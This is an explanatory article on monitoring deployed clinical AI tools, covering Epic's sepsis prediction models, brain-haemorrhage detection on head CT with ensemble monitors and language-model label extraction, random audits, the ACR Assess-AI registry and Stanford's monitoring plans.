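The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The model's first version used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection, a problem called label leakage. Scores from early in a stay are also based on less data, which may explain some of the drop. Even so, monitoring that included every score would have shown a high 0.87 for a model that ranked patients no better than chance before their doctors had acted.

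### More alerts from fewer patients

Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares alerts at Michigan and three other health systems in the week three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case and the week three weeks after it. The number of patients in hospital fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

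Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which helps explain the higher share, because the patients who stayed away were the least likely to trigger an alert. But their absence cannot explain the 410 additional alerts a day, which must have come from sicker patients, a model that handled a new disease badly, or both. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their data cannot separate these explanations. They point out that even accurate alerts would have burdened overstretched staff, and that hospitals had designed their response to the alerts for bacterial sepsis.

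The nurses' complaints were enough to justify a pause without waiting for labels. The number of alerts would also have worked as a signal, since it was available every day.

### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can tune it to its own past patients. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company said this definition did not exist when it developed the first model.

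*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest evaluation so far, covering 227,091 encounters at four US health systems in the months after each switched to the new version of the model. To compare the four systems, the researchers set the model's threshold at each one so that it would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

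| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 when run in the background on the same patients. But most alerts are still false, and a score of 20 would trigger an alert only at Michigan. The last row covers patients who met the criteria within an hour, before the laboratory had returned the blood count that the model needs to give a reliable score. Including them lowers the share of Michigan's sepsis cases that the model detected from 60% to about 42%.

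Epic told the researchers that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations still used the old one, four years after the Michigan study. Epic's separate model for children detected 36% of 189 sepsis cases in emergency departments at eight New York facilities, and about 3% of its alerts were correct, according to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*.

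The measured performance of the second adult version also depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three standard definitions to 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The same scores had an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. A hospital that changed its definition mid-year could easily mistake the resulting change in AUROC for drift.

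The choice of which scores to count matters even more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, in two ways. When each patient was judged by their highest score in the relevant period, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When each hourly score was judged by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences. Tufts tested the model without tuning it to local patients, which may be one reason why Dutta and colleagues, who used a locally trained model, got a higher AUROC of 0.84 for predictions over the same eight hours.

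### A useful model that seems to get worse

None of these methods removes the effect of the alerts. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment. The model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 80.

| | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
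| Flagged, do not deteriorate | 120 | 160 |
| Not flagged, deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, do not deteriorate | 780 | 780 |
| Sensitivity (share of deteriorating patients flagged) | 80 / 100 = 80% | 40 / 60 = 67% |
| Precision (share of flagged patients who deteriorate) | 80 / 200 = 40% | 40 / 200 = 20% |

The model has not changed, and its alerts have spared 40 people from sepsis, but its measured sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 67% and its precision has halved. If the hospital treats the flag as a two-level score, the AUROC drops from 0.83 to 0.75, enough to trigger an alarm set for any drop of more than 0.05.

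Retraining the model on the new outcomes is the obvious response to that alarm, but it could harm patients. The model would learn that patients like these 200 deteriorate 20% of the time. If their new scores fell below the alert threshold, doctors would stop treating them, and the 40 deteriorations that treatment had prevented would return.

### When the treatment becomes the label

The example above uses a label that treatment can prevent. With Sepsis-3, at least in the form that a computer can apply to health records, an alert can help a patient meet the definition. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis if they had signs of organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. An infection counted as suspected if a doctor had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both.

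Among the same 1,000 patients, the 80 whom the model rightly flagged now all count as sepsis cases, including those whom the treatment saved, because they all received cultures and antibiotics. If another 30 flagged patients have organ dysfunction for some other reason, and their doctors order cultures and antibiotics only because of the alert, they count too. If the 20 patients whom the model missed eventually get the same treatment, measured sensitivity is 110 out of 130, or 85%, and precision is 110 out of 200, or 55%. Without alerts, the same model would have had a sensitivity of 80% and a precision of 40%.

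This label doesn't count patients with sepsis who never receive antibiotics, so a case that both the model and the doctor miss isn't recorded as an error for either.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated the accuracy they measured, but they give two reasons for thinking the effect was small. The rate of sepsis was about the same before and after the switch, and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old version. The second reason weakens the first, because if the old alerts had been prompting extra cultures and antibiotics for years, the earlier rate would already include the extra cases. The comparison between the two versions may also be biased, because only the new one was triggering alerts, so any extra labels would have counted mainly in its favour.

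The Tufts and Mass General Brigham studies are more reassuring because clinicians never saw the scores. Their AUROCs under Sepsis-3 were 0.86 and 0.89, within the range that Wong and colleagues found with live alerts. So the alerts probably don't explain much of why the new version ranks patients well. Clinicians' own suspicions may explain some of it. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although leaving out scores from after a blood culture or antibiotics made no difference.

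### Harm that looks like accuracy

A model can also do harm while its performance scores stay good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and it gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

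In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months, with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 50 survive with radiotherapy and 30 without it. While everyone gets radiotherapy, the two groups have similar survival, and a model that favours slow-growing tumours has an AUROC of 0.55. Once the hospital follows the model and withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, the AUROC rises to 0.65 because 20 more of those patients die.

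In the paper's formal version, patients differ in one yes-or-no feature *x*, and before the model arrives doctors treat either everyone or nobody. Afterwards they treat a patient if her predicted probability *f*(*x*) is above a threshold λ. The model is self-fulfilling if

AUC(after) ≥ AUC(before)

and it is harmful if the outcome gets worse for one of the groups. Nothing prevents both from being true at once, and high accuracy on historical data is no protection. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUROC.

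The same change in the AUROC can mean benefit or harm, depending on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now:

| Doctors now treat | Before the model, they treated | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

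Sepsis alerts and the example of the 1,000 patients are closest to the first row. In that example, a falling AUROC was a good sign. The harmful case in that row requires a treatment that hurts the people who get it. For instance, an alert might lead a doctor to give large amounts of fluid to a patient with a failing heart, making the patient worse and the prediction come true. Real hospitals don't fit the table exactly, because doctors treat many patients for sepsis without an alert.

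van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for the same simple setting, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed no outcomes, and so is useless for deciding treatment. The declining calibration that Kopanitsa measured could therefore partly reflect successful care. They conclude that monitoring which puts predictive accuracy first is looking at the wrong quantity.

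### Finding out what would have happened

To correct for the effect of its alerts, a hospital needs to know what would have happened to the flagged patients without them.

The simplest way to find out is to run the software silently, so that it calculates and stores scores but nobody caring for the patients sees them. Mass General Brigham did this before deciding whether to use the model. However, patients can't benefit during a silent run, and the result becomes outdated once the alerts are live. Returning to silent running is also hard. Wong and colleagues write that running both versions silently side by side would have been ideal for their 2026 study, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

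Another way is to keep the alerts on and withhold a few at random. At the rates in the 1,000-patient example, the model would flag 2,000 of 10,000 patients. If the hospital withholds 10% of alerts, no alert appears for 200 of them. About 80 of the 200 deteriorate, so the hospital can estimate the true precision at 40%, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. It can also work out the true sensitivity, because the alerts don't affect the patients whom the model misses. Comparing the 200 with the patients whose alerts appeared also shows whether the alerts help, which measures of accuracy can't show.

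Collecting that information harms patients, because treatment would have kept half of those 80 patients, or 40 people, from deteriorating. The ethical objection to withholding alerts is that the hospital deliberately keeps a doctor from learning that its computer has identified a patient as being in danger. The patient probably doesn't know that she is part of an experiment.

But the figure of 40 assumes that the alerts work, which the hospital usually doesn't know. In 2021 Wong and colleagues wrote that sepsis warning systems had not been shown to reliably improve patient outcomes. False alerts also lead to unnecessary antibiotics and take time from other patients. Patients without an alert still get ordinary care, in which doctors look for sepsis anyway. And hospitals already give alerts to some patients and not others for practical reasons. Michigan began with two units and added a third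 five months later. If it had chosen the order of the units at random, it could have started to learn whether the alerts helped without withholding anything those patients would otherwise have had.

The reply is convincing for a new or unproven model, and would have been very strong for the first version of Epic's, but it weakens as evidence of benefit grows. A hospital with good reason to believe its alerts save lives should not keep withholding 10% of them just to get a clean measure of precision. It could withhold alerts for a limited period, with an independent group able to stop the experiment early, or only for scores just above the threshold, where the benefit is most doubtful. Withholding only those alerts would provide little evidence about the patients at highest risk. Randomised trials of sepsis alerts are feasible. Yasir Tarabichi, a co-author of the 2026 evaluation, and colleagues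 published one in 2022 on a warning system in an emergency department.

Causal adjustment does not require withholding anything. Doctors ignore some alerts, and the method uses the patients they leave untreated to estimate what would have happened to the others without treatment. Suppose that 100 of the 200 flagged patients look ill and 100 look well. Without treatment, 60 of the first group and 20 of the second would deteriorate. Doctors treat 80 of those who look ill and 20 of those who look well. Among the 100 untreated patients, 12 of the 20 who look ill deteriorate, as do 16 of the 80 who look well, for an overall rate of 28%. This is lower than the rate for all flagged patients would be without treatment, because doctors mostly ignored alerts for people who looked well. The two groups are the same size, so averaging their untreated rates gives the correct figure, (60% + 20%) / 2 = 40%.

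The adjustment works only if the records show who looked ill. If a doctor acted on a patient's grey skin but nobody recorded it, the estimate stays near 28%, and no one can detect the mistake from the data. A hospital could instead compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold, who should be similar. But when the score changes every 15 minutes, many of the patients just below the threshold will soon cross it.

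### Counting deaths instead

A hospital could measure whether patients do better instead of how accurate the model is. The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies that measured mortality and found that alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reports a similar claim from Johns Hopkins University that its own system has reduced deaths by nearly 20%.

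Such figures can mislead when a study counts deaths only among patients diagnosed with sepsis. Suppose that 14 of 100 such patients die. After a hospital introduces alerts, its doctors diagnose another 20 mild cases, all of whom survive. The death rate falls from 14% to 11.7%, a relative reduction of 17%, although the alerts have saved no lives. Comparing all patients whose scores crossed the threshold, with and without alerts, is safer because diagnosis then does not affect who is counted.

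That comparison needs a very large number of patients, because most flagged patients don't have sepsis and cannot benefit. If alerts lowered the death rate among flagged patients from 5% to 4.5%, a randomised trial would need about 28,000 flagged patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few hospitals could enrol that many alone. The time to the first dose of antibiotics is much easier to measure, but giving antibiotics faster helps only the patients who need them.

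### What overrides and alert fatigue reveal

Many hospitals would find it easier to count how often staff dismiss alerts. A high dismissal rate can reflect correct judgment, though it is commonly taken as a sign of alert fatigue, in which people see so many false alarms that they stop paying attention. At the thresholds in the 2026 evaluation, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged by Epic's new version did not have sepsis, so a doctor who judged every alert perfectly would dismiss about that share.

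A doctor who had stopped reading the alerts could have the same override rate as one who judged every alert correctly. Suppose 200 of 1,000 alerts are correct. The accurate doctor dismisses the 800 false ones. A doctor who dismisses 80% of alerts at random also dismisses 800, but about 160 of those are for patients with sepsis. To tell the two doctors apart, the hospital has to check what happened to the patients whose alerts they dismissed, which again requires labels. A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating, as is a large difference between two wards with similar patients.

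Hospitals often respond to alert fatigue by silencing repeat alerts for several hours. In the 2026 evaluation, a simulated eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision stayed low. At Tufts, simulating the same silence lowered the hourly AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Tuttle and colleagues think that early false alerts were suppressing later alerts while sepsis was developing. The number of overrides would probably still have fallen, because there were fewer alerts to dismiss.

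Clinicians also cannot override an alert that never appears, and in the first Michigan study, none appeared for two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

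## Brain-haemorrhage detection: checking each scan without a known answer

Bleeding inside the skull can kill within hours, and many hospitals use AI tools to look for it on head CT scans. When a tool flags a possible bleed, it notifies the radiologists so they can read that scan first, though they still read all the others. Some tools have clearance only for prioritising scans, and Christoph Wald of the American College of Radiology stresses in TechTarget's *Exploring ACR's AI quality assurance program for radiology* that such a flag is not a diagnosis.

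A radiologist reads every scan, so something close to the correct answer is soon available, without the long label delay of a readmission model. But it is a paragraph of free text, and somebody has to compare it with the tool's result. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* notes that continuous performance monitoring is not mandatory in radiology practice. If a radiologist spots a bleed that the tool missed, she describes it in her report, but nobody counts the miss. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) says that asking radiologists to grade the tool as they work often meets resistance. ECRI (2026), a US patient-safety organisation, surveyed 124 people, mostly quality and safety managers. In the past year, 31% had come across a clinical AI output they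 thought was wrong, and another 35% were unsure whether they had.

Published averages are a poor substitute for local counts because the share of a tool's flags that are correct depends on prevalence, the share of scans that show a bleed. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies, reports average sensitivity (the share of bleeds that a tool catches) of 94.5% and specificity (the share of scans without a bleed that it correctly clears) of 95.3%. At those rates, if 300 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, the tool flags 284 of them and 33 others, so 90% of its flags are correct. If only 50 show a bleed, it flags 47 of them and 45 others, so just over half of its flags are correct.

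### Five more models examine the scan

A hospital usually can't inspect the inner workings of a commercial tool. It gets only a yes or a no, perhaps with the suspicious images marked. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) present the Ensemble Monitoring Model, a monitor that needs nothing more from the tool.

The researchers, at Stanford University, trained five neural networks of different designs to detect bleeding, using 18,370 scans from a public dataset. Each of these submodels receives the same scan as the commercial tool and gives its own yes or no. The monitor counts how many agree with the tool and converts the count into a confidence level:

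| Tool's result | More confidence | Same confidence | Less confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 5 of 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0, 1 or 2 agree |
| No bleed | 5 of 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | 0 agree |

"Less confidence" is a signal for the radiologist to ignore the tool and read the scan conventionally. The monitor needs labels for training but not for the scan it is checking, so its result can be ready while she is still looking at the images.

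Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,919 Stanford scans, of which 1,315 showed a bleed. The monitor checked a commercial product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five submodels agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |
| All scans | 2,327 | 592 | 20% |

Errors were about four times as likely when there was disagreement. The published counts also imply that 532 of the 592 errors were missed bleeds. The tool caught only 60% of the bleeds, far below the average in the meta-analysis. Perhaps the test set contained unusually difficult scans, but a hospital that relied on the published average would have greatly overestimated how well the tool performed on these patients.

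### How prevalence changes the value of a warning

At Stanford, about 35% of inpatient head CTs showed a bleed, compared with 9% of outpatient scans and 6.5% of emergency scans. Fang and colleagues therefore resampled their data to prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5%. They assumed that a radiologist who reviewed a low-confidence scan would always read it correctly.

For scans that the tool had flagged, the warnings were worthwhile at every prevalence. Reviewing the doubtful scans raised accuracy by a relative 4.7% at 30% prevalence and 38% at 5% prevalence, where a much larger share of the flags were false. The rate of needless reviews never exceeded 0.89%.

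For scans that the tool had cleared, the gain shrank from 3.4% to 0.41% as prevalence fell, while needless reviews rose from 1.1% to 1.4%. Fang and colleagues found a net benefit only at 30%. Converting their percentages into numbers of scans makes the trade look different:

| Prevalence | Bleeds the tool misses, per 1,000 scans | Missed bleeds sent for review | Correctly cleared scans sent for review |
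|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 121 | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | 61 | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | 20 | 4 | 14 |

At 5% prevalence, radiologists would review 14 scans needlessly to find four bleeds. The extra reviews seem worthwhile because missing a bleed is much worse than reviewing a scan needlessly. But radiologists read every scan anyway, so they would probably have found most of the four bleeds without a warning.

The table also shows that the monitor sends back only about a fifth of the missed bleeds at any prevalence. This follows from the thresholds, which require all five submodels to contradict a "no bleed" result before confidence drops. A looser threshold would find more missed bleeds but would also cause more needless reviews.

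### When all six models are wrong

In 138 scans, the tool was wrong and all five submodels agreed with it. Fang and colleagues describe these as 4% of all scans, but they are also 23% of the tool's errors. In each case, the monitor's guidance to the radiologist would have been to trust the tool more. In 117 of the 138, the patient had a bleed that the tool and all five submodels missed.

If each submodel missed 40% of bleeds, as the tool did, and the models' errors were unrelated, all five would miss about 1% of the bleeds that the tool missed (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). All five actually missed 22% of them (117 of 532). The networks had different designs but analysed the same image, and a tiny, faint bleed is hard for any of them to detect. All five can also mistake calcium deposits and tumours for blood.

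Shared training data could make this worse. For a second, open-source tool, the researchers split the public dataset so that the tool and its monitor learned from different scans. They couldn't do this for the commercial tool because they didn't know what its maker had trained it on. But the dataset's licence excludes commercial use, which makes an overlap less likely.

A unanimous result from the six models is still useful, but it is no substitute for reading the scan. At 5% prevalence, the same counts imply that about 2.2% of the scans cleared by the tool contain a bleed, compared with 0.9% of those cleared by all six models.

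A hospital could also chart the models' average agreement each week, as Fang and colleagues suggest, and investigate when it changes. This would reveal a problem if a new scanner made some of the models less accurate. If the scanner degraded all six in the same way, however, their agreement would not change.

The monitor must be rebuilt with labelled scans for each task, and its settings may not suit every ward. Large networks trained on all the data generally worked best, but small networks trained on a twentieth of it did better when only 5% of scans showed a bleed. The researchers think the large networks had become too attuned to the training data, in which 41% of scans showed a bleed. In the later policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report that performance also differed by gender, age and race. They want policymakers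 to consider making vendors enable monitoring as a condition of deployment.

### Extracting labels from radiologists' reports

Language models can extract the missing label from the radiologist's written report. Flanders and colleagues tried this on 29,766 head CTs taken at 14 hospitals between July 2024 and April 2025. A commercial tool from Viz.ai had flagged 1,469 of the scans. Nine language models then read the impression, the short summary at the end of each report, and answered whether it described a bleed. Eight were open-source and ran locally, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers also combined the eight open-source models' answers into a consensus, which required at least four to agree.

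Two radiologists read 1,726 of the impressions to check the models' answers. They set aside 236 (14%) as ambiguous or incomplete. For instance, an impression that says only "no change" can't be interpreted without the previous report. Among the remaining 1,490, the best open-source model, Llama 3.3, recognised 85% of the reports that described a bleed, and 78% of its positive answers were right. The smallest model did no better than chance. A common mistake was counting scalp bruising as bleeding inside the skull.

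These figures probably understate how well the models read ordinary reports, because the radiologists mainly reviewed cases in which the consensus and the Viz.ai tool disagreed. Rohren and colleagues got much better results from a random sample. *Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection* describes how they used ChatGPT-4 Turbo to monitor another tool across 332,809 scans, with radiologists reviewing 200 of the 13,569 scans that the tool had flagged. Flanders and colleagues note that this review found one report in which the language model had overlooked a bleed, and no ambiguous reports. But the sample included only flagged scans, so it cannot show how many bleeds the tool missed among the other 319,240.

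A small labelling error matters when bleeds are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed and the tool detects every one. If the language model mislabels ten reports of scalp bruising as bleeds, the tool will appear to have missed ten of 60, and its measured sensitivity will be 83%.

The choice of language model also changes the result. Flanders and colleagues scored the Viz.ai tool against four sets of labels using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The tool scored 0.52 against GPT-4o's labels and 0.57 against the combined labels of all nine models, although its own answers hadn't changed. Switching language models could therefore be mistaken for drift in the tool, much as a new definition of sepsis can. Flanders and colleagues conclude that a group of models is more reliable than one. The higher score is weak support for that,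 because labels can agree more with the tool without being more accurate.

The main attraction of this approach is its scale. Chavoshi, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to help evaluate a commercial tool on 52,719 scans from one year. Their 36 labels covered features such as the type, location and size of a bleed, so a hospital could check whether its tool missed small bleeds in particular. They tuned the instructions to GPT-4o on 400 reports and tested them on 100, so there were few examples of any one kind of bleed.

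### When the radiologist has already seen the answer

All the radiologists in the study by Flanders and colleagues could see the tool's result when they wrote their reports. The tool may therefore have influenced the labels used to evaluate it, a problem called incorporation bias.

Suppose a tool catches 90 of 100 bleeds. Radiologists who haven't seen its results also catch those 90, plus nine of the ten it missed. Measured against their reports, the tool's sensitivity is 90 out of 99, or 91%, close to the true 90%. Now suppose that seeing a "no bleed" result makes the radiologists less watchful, and they catch only five of the ten. Measured sensitivity rises to 90 out of 95, or 95%, because the radiologists missed four more bleeds. The tool has not improved, and four more patients have a bleed that nobody noticed.

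How often this happens is uncertain. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* describes a study of 9,954 head CTs at one centre, in which radiologists were about as accurate after the centre introduced an AI tool as before. This is evidence against a large effect, at least among the emergency and neurological radiologists who took part.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, found a more worrying pattern with chest X-rays. At each of two British hospital trusts, four readers accepted or rejected an AI tool's output in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other, although neither of the study's two tools had been updated. Luis and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes the monitoring platform,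 think the rise suggests growing automation bias, a tendency to defer to the machine. The readers could also have learned when the tool was right. A monitor that tracked only agreement would have recorded an improvement in either case.

The remedy is to have a radiologist read some scans without seeing the tool's result. This takes expert time, so the hospital has to decide how many scans it needs to check this way.

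### What a random audit can establish

The question is most pressing when no radiologist reads the image. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider letting AI report normal chest X-rays without human input, which UK law currently prohibits. Hospitals usually find reporting errors through discrepancy audits, which depend on a radiologist's report, but there is no such report if the AI works alone. They argue that relying on incident reports would not be enough either, because staff report few incidents involving medical devices. They propose that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI calls normal.

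Suppose that radiologists check 300 of these and find no misses. If 1% of the AI's "normal" results were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%, but it can't rule out a rate of, say, 0.8%. A handy approximation for an audit with no misses is to divide 3 by the number of images.

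| Images audited | Highest plausible miss rate if the audit finds no misses | If it finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

A 1% limit can still allow many missed findings. If the AI calls 20,000 X-rays a year normal, 1% is 200 patients. The rate is a share of the "normal" results, whereas sensitivity is a share of the patients who have something wrong with them. Suppose a head CT tool clears about 925 of 1,000 scans in a unit where 50 of the 1,000 show a bleed. If 1% of the cleared scans are wrong, the tool has missed about nine of the 50 bleeds, or 18%. Even if an audit of 300 cleared scans found no missed bleeds, the hospital could not rule out with 95% confidence that the tool misses one bleed in six.

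The calculation assumes that the auditors are always right. If they spot only 80% of the misses, the limit after a clean audit of 300 rises from 1% to about 1.25%. They also need to agree on what counts as a miss, and Nash and colleagues point out that radiologists have no standard definition of a normal chest X-ray.

Auditors may look less carefully if they know that every image in the sample has passed as normal. Mixing the sample into their ordinary work would hide which images those are. Nash and colleagues suggest such mixing because radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays may gradually lose their sense of what normal looks like.

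An ensemble can make an audit more efficient. Suppose a tool clears 10,000 head CTs, and its five submodels all agree on 6,000 of them. The hospital audits 100 of those and finds one miss, then audits 200 of the other 4,000 and finds eight. Scaling up each group gives an estimated 60 + 160 = 220 missed bleeds, or 2.2%. Dividing nine misses by 300 scans would give 3%, which is too high because the audit deliberately oversampled the doubtful scans. If the hospital skipped the 6,000 unanimous results, it would never discover the bleeds that all six models had missed.

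### Comparing hospitals through Assess-AI

A hospital that sees its AI tool's performance drop has trouble telling whether the problem is specific to that hospital. Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology (ACR), lets it compare itself with other hospitals. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026) explain how the registry works in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*. Participating sites send in the AI's results, the radiologists' reports and details such as the type of scanner, after removing information that identifies patients. A language model extracts labels from the reports, and the registry calculates concordance, the rate at which the AI and the reports agree. When they disagree, hospital staff can view the scan, the report and the AI's output side by side to find out why. Brain haemorrhage is one of 12 uses listed in the ACR's *JACR publishes Assess-AI technical framework for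 ongoing monitoring of clinical Imaging AI* (2026).

Comparing hospitals helps to locate a fault. In one scenario that Coombs and colleagues describe, concordance dips after a scanner software upgrade, and staff find the connection by filtering the results by scanner and software version. If other hospitals with the same AI tool but older scanner software see no dip, the upgrade is the likely cause. If concordance falls everywhere after the vendor releases a new version of the tool, the new version is the likely cause, and the vendor should explain the drop.

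A registry also collects enough cases to measure a tool's sensitivity to rare bleeds. Suppose one kind of bleed appears in one scan per 1,000, and a hospital does 10,000 head CTs a year. If the tool's sensitivity for that kind fell from 90% to 80%, expected misses at the hospital would rise from one a year to two, which nobody would notice. Across 50 such hospitals, they would rise from 50 to 100.

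Hospitals have to compare their results with those of similar facilities. Coombs and colleagues warn that a smaller share of flags will be correct where bleeds are less common than in the data behind the FDA's clearance. An outpatient centre could look worse than a trauma centre for that reason alone. The registry therefore also lets hospitals compare their results with those of facilities matched by features such as region and trauma level, as the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI* explains.

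But concordance is unreliable when the labels are wrong. If radiologists everywhere overlook the same faint bleeds after seeing a "no bleed" result, every hospital's figures will look fine, and so will the national benchmark. Blind audits could correct for this, and a registry would reduce the number of scans each hospital has to audit. If 50 hospitals each had 60 randomly chosen cleared scans read blind, and none of the 3,000 scans contained a missed bleed, that would put the average miss rate below about 0.1%. However, 60 scans would reveal very little about any one hospital.

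## Stanford Health Care: who reads the dashboard and who acts

If a hospital learns from a registry that its AI tool is underperforming, it still has to decide who investigates and what they may change. Stanford Health Care, Stanford University's hospital system, tries to settle this in a monitoring plan for each tool. The plan specifies which metrics to measure, when to review them, who must act when they change, and what that person should do (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*).

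The plans cover system integrity (whether the software runs and its data arrive), performance (whether its outputs are accurate) and impact (whether clinicians and patients benefit). According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper, engineers are responsible for system integrity, data scientists and informaticists for performance, and business analysts and the tool's owners for impact. The summary also reports that 12 deployed systems have such plans, and describes monthly, quarterly and yearly reviews.

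OwnYourAI also mentions an acceptance band of 75% to 125% for deciding whether to retrain or retire a model. If those are percentages of the expected value, a model with an expected precision of 20% would need attention if its precision fell below 15% or rose above 25%. The upper limit makes sense because measured precision can jump when a label changes, as it can with sepsis. But the same band would be far too wide for the AUROC, because a model expected to score 0.80 could fall to 0.60 before anyone had to act.

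### A model that looks for artery disease

In May 2025, Stanford began using a model to find patients with undiagnosed peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs that can lead to amputation. According to *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* (Tsering, 2025), the model examines the diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and prescriptions of primary care patients. The patients it identifies answer questions about symptoms, online or at the clinic. If they have symptoms, their doctor gets a notification and can refer them to a vascular clinic for a test that compares blood flow in the limbs with blood pressure in the arm.

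Patients can drop out at any of these steps. Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients, 600 answer the questions, and 240 of those have symptoms. Doctors refer 120, of whom 90 get the test and 45 turn out to have the disease. Half of the tested patients have it, so the model's performance looks good. But doctors referred only half of the patients with symptoms, and retraining the model would not change that.

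Something like this apparently happened. OwnYourAI reports that an impact review found process measures below their required thresholds, Stanford changed the workflow, and more patients were then examined for the disease. It doesn't give the size of the improvement. Patients with low scores never enter this process, so the test results cannot show how many cases the model misses.

### ChatEHR and the limits of a fixed test

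Stanford applies the same three parts to ChatEHR, which gives a large language model access to a patient's medical record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of using it. An automation performs one fixed task, such as checking whether a patient is eligible for a transfer. A chat window lets clinicians ask anything about the record.

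For each automation, staff assemble a set of past records with answers that clinicians have approved. They rerun this benchmark whenever the provider updates or withdraws the underlying language model, and use the result to decide whether to update or replace it. They also extract some of the same patients' records again and compare them with the stored copies. If answers based on the stored records get worse, the language model is the likely cause. If the new copies differ from the stored ones, the problem is probably in the data feed or in how staff document care.

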